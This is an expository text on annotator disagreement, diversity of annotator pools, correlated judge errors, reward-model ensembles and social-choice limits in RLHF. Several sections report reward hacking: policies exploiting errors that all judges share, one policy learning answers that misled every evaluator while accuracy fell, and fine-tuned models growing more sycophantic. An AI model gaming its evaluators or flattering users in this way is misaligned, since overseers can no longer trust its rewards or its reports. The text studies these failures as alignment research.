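Differences over religion or tradition account for only part of the disagreement in ordinary preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

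The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and classified the likely causes. The main ones were as follows, and a pair could have more than one:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
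| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree about a response that contains errors because some miss the errors or consider them less serious. Most other disagreements seem to come from real differences in what people want, and many concern style. Annotators tend to favour longer answers overall, but they often disagree about how much detail is right. Correcting the reward for length can remove the general bias towards longer answers, but it can't give a short answer to one person and a long one to another.

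Standard reward models handled these cases badly, favouring one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the majority's choice for each pair, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On MultiPref, the reward model gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning where annotators largely agreed, 80% where they were divided, and 82% where they had significant preferences in opposite directions.

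Optimisation makes this misplaced confidence worse. An 80% chance that one response beats another corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. If a base policy gives two responses with this gap equally often, training it with an optimisation strength of λ = 2 would make it choose the higher-scoring one 94% of the time, even if people were evenly split between them.

Training on every annotator's label should in principle bring the prediction closer to 50% for divided pairs. It did make the reward model less confident, but almost equally for agreed pairs (67% on average) and divided ones (66%). In HelpSteer2, the reward models were three to four percentage points less confident about divided pairs than agreed ones. Keeping the individual labels was therefore not enough for a standard reward model to detect disagreement between annotators.

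The researchers found that language models used as evaluators also tend to pick a clear winner when annotators disagree. These evaluators unduly penalised systems that asked users to clarify an ambiguous request or refused an unsafe one.

### Training on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly tested how the choice of annotators changes a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated responses to five gender-related prompts. An uncensored language model wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as someone such as a Republican voter or an empathetic person. Participants rated toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on five-point scales. Each response had about three raters on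 average, and in 85% of cases they did not all give the same rating.

Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in points on the five-point scale.

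The team then used DPO to fine-tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs. Training on women's ratings led to toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Ali and colleagues describe these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. The choice of group had no significant effect on the quality that the ratings did not cover.

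The method of combining ratings had a larger effect. This table shows the change in toxicity compared with the models before fine-tuning:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

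Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Requiring full agreement may have done very poorly simply because it left too little data. If raters disagreed in 85% of cases, only 15% would remain.

Averaging leaves one label per response, as majority voting does, yet it performed almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that majority voting discards useful information about how strongly people reacted. It doesn't show that a model benefits from training on the disagreement itself, because averaging removes that too. Toxicity also fell more with a three-point rating scale (by 0.225) than with a yes-or-no scale (by 0.198).

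Training models on both toxicity and emotional awareness ratings reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 for training on toxicity ratings alone. The combined training brought no significant gain in emotional awareness over training on either kind of rating alone.

Ali and colleagues argue that inclusive methods improve safety and do not have to be traded against it. Their group comparisons fit this poorly, because adding men's ratings to a pool of women's would presumably make the model more toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whose idea of toxicity is right. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it is a single judge, and its standard may be closer to some groups' than to others'. A developer who hired only women because their ratings produced the best scores would create another narrow pool.

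In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people judge the results instead. They brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and had each talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They fine-tuned the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third to learn each person's preferences as well. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

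On a 100-point scale, participants rated the model trained on pooled preferences 4.3 points above the ordinary one. Learning individual preferences added only another 1.5 points. People may have a lot in common, but the personalised model also had little to learn from in the PRISM data. The median participant had supplied 19 comparisons, and the responses being compared often reflected values too similar for participants' choices to reveal much about their own.

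The experiment does not show that the pool's diversity caused the improvement, because it had no comparison model trained on the same amount of data from a narrow group. Much of the pooled model's lead disappeared after the researchers accounted for its longer responses. Both types of fine-tuned model were more sycophantic than the others, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants tended to reward this. Drawing the pool from dozens of countries had not removed the bias towards longer responses or the bias towards sycophantic ones.

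### What demographic labels miss

People within a demographic group often disagree. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' moral values or individual rating behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did. They add that this information is difficult and costly to collect, which helps explain why researchers keep using demographic categories.

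Demographics did not seem to be much use for tailoring answers in PRISM-X. Some participants talked to a model whose prompt described their age, gender, employment status and similar details, and gave it an average rating of 52. The average was 59 when the prompt also summarised the participant's past preferences, and 65 for the model that had learned from participants' ratings. The prompted models wrote shorter answers, which probably accounts for much of their disadvantage.

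People from the same country can disagree along ethnic and regional lines. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. An annotator pool could therefore include the right number of Malaysians and still represent only one side.

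In their own study, 20 Malaysians judged whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three responses per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. This is weaker evidence of distinct cultural perspectives than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive, since some of the less popular responses reflected coherent local or practical views. The 79% figure does show that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice can't record.

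People may also mean different things by the same word. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the short instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Some people who asked for truthfulness wanted cited sources, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safeguards should be. Two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify a sample of the instructions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

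Balancing a pool by age, gender and ethnicity also does not correct for traits that all its members share. Everyone in PRISM was an English speaker who did paid tasks on the same online platform. If such people tend to judge quickly, or to like confident answers more than the public does, the tendency would appear in every demographic group, so comparing groups would not reveal it.

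## What averaging over several judges removes, and what it leaves

People often defend diverse annotator pools on grounds of fairness, but they can also defend them on grounds of accuracy, because people in different positions notice different mistakes. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) make this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, drawing on the philosophy of science. They argue that the blind spots in one point of view often become visible only when it is compared with another. In primatology, one of their examples, researchers credited male animals with shaping social hierarchies and overlooked the females' part until more women entered the field. González Barman and colleagues suggest that developers might even ask some annotators to judge as liberals and others as conservatives, so that their judgements diverge.

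The comparison with science is limited, because primatologists read and argue about one another's papers, while annotators usually work alone. If two annotators prefer different answers, both labels go into the dataset and neither annotator has to respond to the other. González Barman and colleagues do want a varied panel to deliberate over the annotators' instructions, where discussion could expose blind spots. Averaging the labels is a weaker corrective than discussion, but it does cancel mistakes in opposite directions. The more often annotators make the same mistakes, the less averaging removes.

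### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose J judges score the same responses. They could be annotators, reward models or language models. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. Then:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The formula comes from adding up J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by J². A panel of J correlated judges is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent ones:

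effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.2, the first ten judges provide most of the available benefit, and the next 90 add the equivalent of little more than one independent judge. Ten judges at ρ = 0.05 provide more benefit than any number at ρ = 0.2. So a developer who already has a few dozen similar annotators would gain much more from finding people who make different mistakes than from hiring more similar ones.

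When ρ is positive, each judge's error splits into a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the individual part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. Errors do harm only when they vary from one response to another, as extra points for length do, so a judge who is equally generous to every answer does no harm.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which is about combining several models to generate answers, uses the same formula to calculate a panel's accuracy. Suppose each judge picks the better of two answers 69% of the time. Ten judges with independent errors would together be right 94% of the time. If their errors were correlated at ρ = 0.2, they would be right 83% of the time, and adding more judges could not raise that above 87%.

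### What selection can exploit

Average accuracy says little about over-optimisation, which depends on the errors in the highest-scoring responses. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) bound those errors for best-of-n. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose that errors are light-tailed, as in a bell curve. If the panel picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, then, leaving aside any constant generosity:

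expected overstatement of the winner's quality ≤ √(2v ln n)

The winner's expected quality also falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount. The next table gives the bound on overstatement when each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1:

| Candidates (n) | One judge | 10 judges, ρ = 0.2 | 100 judges, ρ = 0.2 | 100 judges, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
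| 100 | 3.03 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 0.43 |

Averaging over a panel with correlated errors mostly delays over-optimisation. The bound is 1.67 for one judge choosing among four candidates. Ten judges at ρ = 0.2 reach that bound at about 140 candidates, and 100 judges at about 780. If the judges share some error, enough candidates will push the bound past any level, however large the panel.

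These upper bounds are loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The result also applies better to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay as well behaved throughout the search, and they warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against its judges.

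### Why agreement proves little

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without outside information, checking whether judges agree can't reveal the errors they share. Suppose five judges all give a concise answer 6 points and a padded one 8. The padded answer may really be two points better. Or both answers may deserve 7, with every judge taking a point off for brevity and adding one for padding. The scores are identical in the two cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the cases.

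Judges who disagree less can even have a less accurate average. Suppose ten judges each make errors with a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, their scores for a response have an average variance of 0.9, and the error in their average has a variance of 0.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance among their scores falls to 0.09, but the variance of the error in their average rises to 0.91, about nine times as high. This limits any method that discounts a response when judges disagree about it.

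Finding a shared error requires an outside measure of quality, such as a mathematics answer that a program can check. A single stronger judge is a poor substitute because its own random errors look the same as an error the whole panel shares. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this problem. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families, the judges' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. This left no reliable measure of quality for the open-ended prompts, where developers most need human preferences.

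Their tests on real models used few judges and weak generators. In one, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. This probably understates the panel's independence, because the test measured errors against another learned judge. In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval: 0.3 to 5.8). It still selected a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, although 37% had one among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average.

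### Ensembles of reward models

Most of the evidence on averaging and over-optimisation comes from ensembles, in which developers train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, adapted Gao's set-up. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples.

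The scores from five reward models can be combined by taking their average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. Suppose all five models give one response 3 points, while another gets 2 points from four models and 9 from the fifth. Plain averaging picks the second response, whose average is 3.4, because one model overrates it. Taking the lowest score picks the first response, and so does subtracting a penalty of half the variance.

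With best-of-n and up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single proxy by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to 70% or 75% when they were noisy. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance removed over-optimisation, but the plain average still over-optimised when labels were noisy. With PPO, taking the lowest score or penalising variance reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (λ = 100) prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the policy's gold reward.

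Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pre-trained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times with different seeds. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pre-training onwards with those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used human preference data. The third rewarded news summaries for consistency with the source.

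On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. They differed much more once selection began. Two models with different pre-training chose a different winner from the same 16 responses more than half the time. The ensembles with different pre-training also worked better. In the Reddit task with the largest reward models, best-of-n beat the base policy at these rates, according to a still larger reward model:

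| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pre-training | 90.0% |

But some habits became more common under every ensemble. In the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data contained lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained them. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the annotators had favoured longer ones only slightly. In the news task, summaries got shorter and left out figures, because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores did not prevent them.

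### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from which errors each experiment allowed. Coste and colleagues used one gold model to supply the labels and judge the results, so apart from random flips, the labels had no errors for the proxies to learn. The remaining errors came from small proxies fitting noisy data. These errors depend heavily on the random seed, so an ensemble is good at catching them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels on two tasks and read the trained policies' outputs, so they could see a bias toward lists or length that every reward model had learned.

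This also helps explain why the cautious rules did so well in the first study and little better than the average in the second. Taking the lowest of five scores helps if at least one model scores the response correctly, but not if all five are wrong in the same direction.

This explanation is incomplete, because the lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the annotators can't simply have taught the reward models to favour them. More likely, the models extrapolated from the data to unfamiliar text in the same way, which Eisenstein and colleagues suggest is the general reason ensembles miss such faults. Shared errors can therefore come from the models as well as the annotators. The experiments also trained their policies differently. One followed a single run over time, while the other trained to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty, which makes over-optimisation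 more likely to appear.

The judge that scores the result also affects how much over-optimisation researchers detect. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they also scored results with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, they found more cases where further optimisation lowered quality.

### Later work on ensembles

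Some later work builds ensembles that need fewer resources. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gave one reward model three final layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This took less memory than three separate models and resisted over-optimisation about as well, which suggests that there was little independent judgement among the separate models. The experiment again used a gold model, so it couldn't reveal faults in the labels. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other designs that need fewer resources, including averaging the parameters of several reward models, and cites work that stresses diversity in the reward signals.

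Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that averaging reward models works if the models' errors average to zero for every response. They compare the policy optimal for the average of J reward models with the one optimal for the gold reward. The gap in gold reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√J, so using four times as many models halves it. They leave systematic bias to future work.

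If the condition fails, their argument still bounds the gap by a constant times the typical size of the error in the averaged reward. With ρ = 0.2, that typical size can fall only to √0.2, or about 45%, of a single model's, however many models are averaged. The constant also depends on λ, because the error affects the optimal policy through exp(λ × error). If averaging halves an error and a developer then doubles λ, the error affects the optimal policy as much as it did before.

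An experiment with language models as judges shows this limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on the verdicts of a group of evaluators instead of on known answers to mathematics problems. The group gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator did, but in both cases accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had found ways of answering that misled every evaluator in the group.

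### From reward models to people

Applying these results to annotators is an inference that needs some caution. In an ensemble, every reward model scores every response, so a developer can see where the models disagree and act on it. Annotators' labels usually go into one dataset that trains one reward model, and their disagreement shows up only as a smaller gap in reward between responses, if at all. None of the cautious rules can be applied, because each response has only one score.

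Better labels also leave the reward model's own mistakes in place. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that the reward model and the policy were imperfect even when the labels came from one perfectly aligned annotator. If the T5 models' bias towards lists came from extrapolation, more varied annotators might not have removed it unless they had seen answers full of lists.

Annotators also differ in what they want. The formula treats every departure from the average as an error, which makes sense for careless slips. But when a religious annotator and a secular one want different answers about grief, averaging removes a real difference along with the mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each annotator a separate reliability, so that careless annotators count for less. This extension still assumes that everyone ranks responses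 by the same underlying reward, so someone with unusual values would look unreliable.

With those reservations, we can use the formula to judge any plan to diversify a pool by whether the plan lowers the correlation between the annotators' errors on the bias in question. Varying the annotators' nationality might lower it for a political bias but not for a preference for long answers. AlpacaFarm, the simulator by Dubois and colleagues, has 13 artificial annotators built from three language models and many prompts. One was instructed to favour long answers and another to favour short ones. As a group they still preferred the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for the human annotators. The human annotators also preferred answers with lists 69% of the time.

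Common ways of recruiting annotators may raise the correlation between their errors. Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 of 34 crowd workers who agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 70% of the time. OpenAI also used agreement with researchers to select the InstructGPT contractors. Such screening removes careless people and, presumably, some careful people with different tastes. Suppose it halves the variance of each annotator's error, from 1 to 0.5, but raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.4. One screened annotator is then better than one unscreened annotator. With ten of each, however, the unscreened group has the lower error variance, 0.19 against 0.23, and the gap widens as both groups grow.

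### Random noise and differences between annotators

The main AlpacaFarm comparison added differences between annotators and random label flips together, but an appendix separates them. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on four kinds of simulated labels and tested each with best-of-n:

| Simulated annotators | No flipped labels | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | Win rate keeps rising | Over-optimisation |
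| 13 varied annotators | Win rate keeps rising | Strongest over-optimisation |

Random label flips produced most of the over-optimisation, and 25% was the lowest flip rate tested that produced any. Differences between annotators did not cause over-optimisation on their own, at least over the range tested, but they seemed to make it worse when the labels were already noisy.

Human annotators are hard to place in this table. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one judgement differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the 13 simulated annotators, 43% for the 13 with flipped labels, and 35% for people. Human labels therefore varied more than the labels that caused no trouble, but less than the flipped labels, which caused the most. The simulated annotators also differed in model and prompt, which may be a poor imitation of how people's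 values differ.

They then had people compare the trained models with an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on the 13 annotators with flipped labels won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% it started from. The policy trained on the consistent GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. Consistency helped among the simulated judges. But the human labels produced the best policy despite being much less consistent than GPT-4's, probably because they came from the same kind of people who judged the result.

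### Why a varied pool can look like a noisy one

Most preference datasets have only one or a few labels for each pair of responses. Suppose 70% of a varied pool would prefer answer A and 30% answer B, each for good reasons. If one randomly chosen person labels the pair, they have a 30% chance of choosing B. In the training data, that label is indistinguishable from a careless annotator's mistake in a pool that agrees on A.

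A narrow pool might agree on A 95% of the time. Its labels are more consistent but give the wrong picture of the wider population. We can compare the two pools by how far each typically misses the true figure of 70%, counting both chance and bias:

| Labels on pairs of this kind | Narrow pool's typical error | Varied pool's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 46 points |
| 3 | 28 points | 26 points |
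| 10 | 26 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 25 points | 5 points |

With one label, the narrow pool gives the better estimate. The varied pool is more accurate at three labels and much more accurate at ten. The narrow pool's error never falls below 25 points because those points are bias, which averaging does not remove.

The labels don't all have to be on the same pair, since a reward model can learn from similar pairs. This works well for common choices, such as between a short answer and a long one. For rare topics there may be too few similar pairs, and a varied pool could leave the reward model with a worse estimate than a narrow pool would. The policy would then have more errors to exploit, so diversity might increase over-optimisation in the short run even though it removes some shared bias. AlpacaFarm's 13 annotators are mild evidence against a large effect, since their differences alone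 did no visible damage.

This is another reason to collect several labels on each pair that people are likely to disagree on, even if a fixed budget then covers fewer prompts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of the error the annotators share, and we can't tell that from the labels alone.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the diversity of a human annotator pool and measured how a language model's quality rises and falls as optimisation increases. Ali and colleagues varied whose ratings they used to train a model but did not increase the optimisation step by step, and PRISM-X had no comparison model trained on a narrow pool.

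The nearest test, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used crowd workers' comparisons of short movements by simulated robots. The researchers trained reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators, keeping other settings the same, and then trained policies on the resulting rewards. With a single reward model, task performance fell as the pool grew. Their own design, which blends four specialised reward components in proportions that depend on the movement, was barely affected.

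This fits the worry that merging varied labels into one model loses something, but the experiment changed the size of the pool more than its diversity. If the researchers picked annotators at random, a group of ten already contains about 90% of the variation between individuals in the population, and a group of 100 contains 99%. That small increase is unlikely to explain much of the decline, which might instead come from the larger group having more careless workers or fewer labels from each person. The study also reports final performance on tasks with a known goal, such as running forwards, so it doesn't show whether the reward kept rising while quality fell.

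*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates three annotators who judge states that look good but are traps. One judges accurately, another finds the traps moderately appealing, and the third is erratic. The method discounts a state's reward when the three disagree. The set-up includes an accurate annotator and keeps the same three annotators throughout. If all three had liked the traps equally, they would have agreed, and the method would not have discounted the traps' reward.

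A direct test would need two pools of equally careful annotators, one narrow and one varied, giving the same number of comparisons on the same responses. Researchers would train a reward model on each pool's labels, run best-of-n with up to several thousand candidates, and have people rate the winners at each value of n. Repeating this with one label per pair and with ten would separate the effect of apparent noise from the effect of reducing shared bias. The raters would have to come from outside both pools, because members of either pool might share its biases.

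## What one reward model makes of people who disagree

A reward model gives each response one score, so fitting it to labels from a diverse pool means combining many people's conflicting choices into a single ranking, even if the labels are perfect. Elections pose the same problem, and social choice theory studies mathematically how groups can solve it. Researchers have used this theory to work out which voting rule standard preference training resembles.

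### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody is careless, and everyone judges every pair. The table shows how often each response wins its comparisons:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
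| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose a majority of annotators prefers response A to each of its rivals, B and C. B can still have the highest average win rate if everyone prefers it to C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard preference learning ranks responses by this average, a rule voting theorists call Borda count, so B would get the highest reward.

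The result follows from how the Bradley–Terry model fits data. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so the rewards must follow the order of the actual averages. In the example, the best-fitting rewards put B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
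|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model's average win rates are all correct. For example, it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time, which averages 70%. But it predicts the wrong winner between A and B, and more labels from the same people would not correct this.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. It tends towards Borda count, but any particular model may deviate from it.

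### The choice of rivals

If we remove C from the comparisons, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward. Including C gives B the higher reward instead, even though C is nobody's first choice.

In preference training, each response is compared with whatever other responses the developers sampled. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, gives a version of the theorem that weights each of these alternatives by how often it is sampled. In the example, B then wins if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses, and A wins if C makes up less. Language models often write many near-copies of the same answer, so the sampling model's repetition could determine which response the reward model ranks first when people disagree.

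Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It makes the rewards provably stable when someone adds near-duplicates, but a developer has to decide what counts as a close neighbour, and readers may disagree about whether two answers that differ by one sentence are near-copies or opposites.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would win. Paid annotators probably have little motive to do this, and they rarely know which other comparisons are in the dataset. An organised group of users clicking feedback buttons might have both the motive and the knowledge.

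### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% and each loses 1 point of value from seeing the information, while each of the others gains 20. Including it would add 3.2 points of value per user on average. But 80% of the labels would favour leaving it out, so a reward model would score the answer that includes it about 1.4 points lower.

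They also note that this problem doesn't arise when people's departures from a response's average value are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ranking by win rate then gives the same order as ranking by average value. This condition reasonably describes ordinary variation in taste, but it fails for the Pell Grant example, where opinions vary far more about one answer than about the other.

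Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method that deterministically turns such comparisons into scores can always recover the order of average values, even with unlimited data, because populations with different average values can produce identical comparisons. It also isn't obvious that strong feelings should always count for more. Borda count limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous.

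### From a narrow majority to near-certainty

As with sycophancy, optimisation can turn a slight preference in the labels into a nearly fixed behaviour. If annotators split 55 to 45 between two responses, the reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.2. The table shows how often the optimal policy then gives the majority's response, for this split and others:

| Annotators' split | Reward gap | Base policy | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 |
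|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.04 | 50% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 70–30 | 0.85 | 50% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 55–45 | 0.20 | 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |

In the second row, the policy at λ = 20 is only 0.6 nats from the base policy, so here too a KL limit would probably not help. The reward model is also correct, since it predicts the 55–45 split exactly. If each person is satisfied only when they get the response they prefer, going from the base policy to λ = 20 raises average satisfaction from 50% to 55% but lowers the minority's satisfaction from 50% to 2%. An experiment that measured only the average would find no over-optimisation.

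Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute this mainly to the base policy. When λ is 1 and the base policy is even, the optimal policy reproduces the annotators' split. When the base policy is lopsided, as in the table's last row, the optimal policy inherits the imbalance even with a perfect reward model. A response that has zero probability under the base policy still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however many annotators prefer it.

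One test of how common lopsided base policies are used pairs of responses sampled from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence about minority views than it may seem, because a text's probability shrinks with every token. If each token has a 50% chance, a response ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely. A policy could therefore express two opinions equally often and still give very different probabilities to two particular texts that express them.

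Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability across responses. The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), whatever the base policy. In its simplest form this made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, so they applied it only to responses that were already reasonably likely under the base policy. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's responses also more than doubled in length and became less varied by the researchers' own measure of entropy.

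Matching the split has a drawback too, because fewer people get the response they prefer. If 55% of people prefer one response and the policy gives it 55% of the time, a random person gets their preferred response 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), compared with 55% if the policy always gave the majority's response. Matching makes sense if the aim is to represent a range of opinion, for example when a model suggests arguments about a disputed question, but it makes less sense for someone who wants one good answer.

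### When everyone agrees and the score does not

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two of them:

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the reward model produces it.

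When each response can be scored independently, Borda count satisfies the first axiom but violates the second, as the A, B, C example shows. Real reward models can't score responses independently, because they use the same parameters for every response. Ge and colleagues study a simple version in which each response has a fixed list of features and training sets only the weight of each feature. They prove that the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses can then violate both axioms.

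A fitted reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. The proof uses annotators who agree for different reasons. Suppose one answer is slightly less formal and slightly more detailed than another. Most annotators like both formality and detail but care far more about detail, so they prefer the first answer. The rest dislike formality and are indifferent to detail, so they prefer it too. The reward model has to fit one pair of weights for everyone, and many other comparisons may push it towards rewarding formality and giving little weight to detail. It then scores the answer everyone prefers below the other. Because the two answers are nearly identical, this error barely affects the overall fit.

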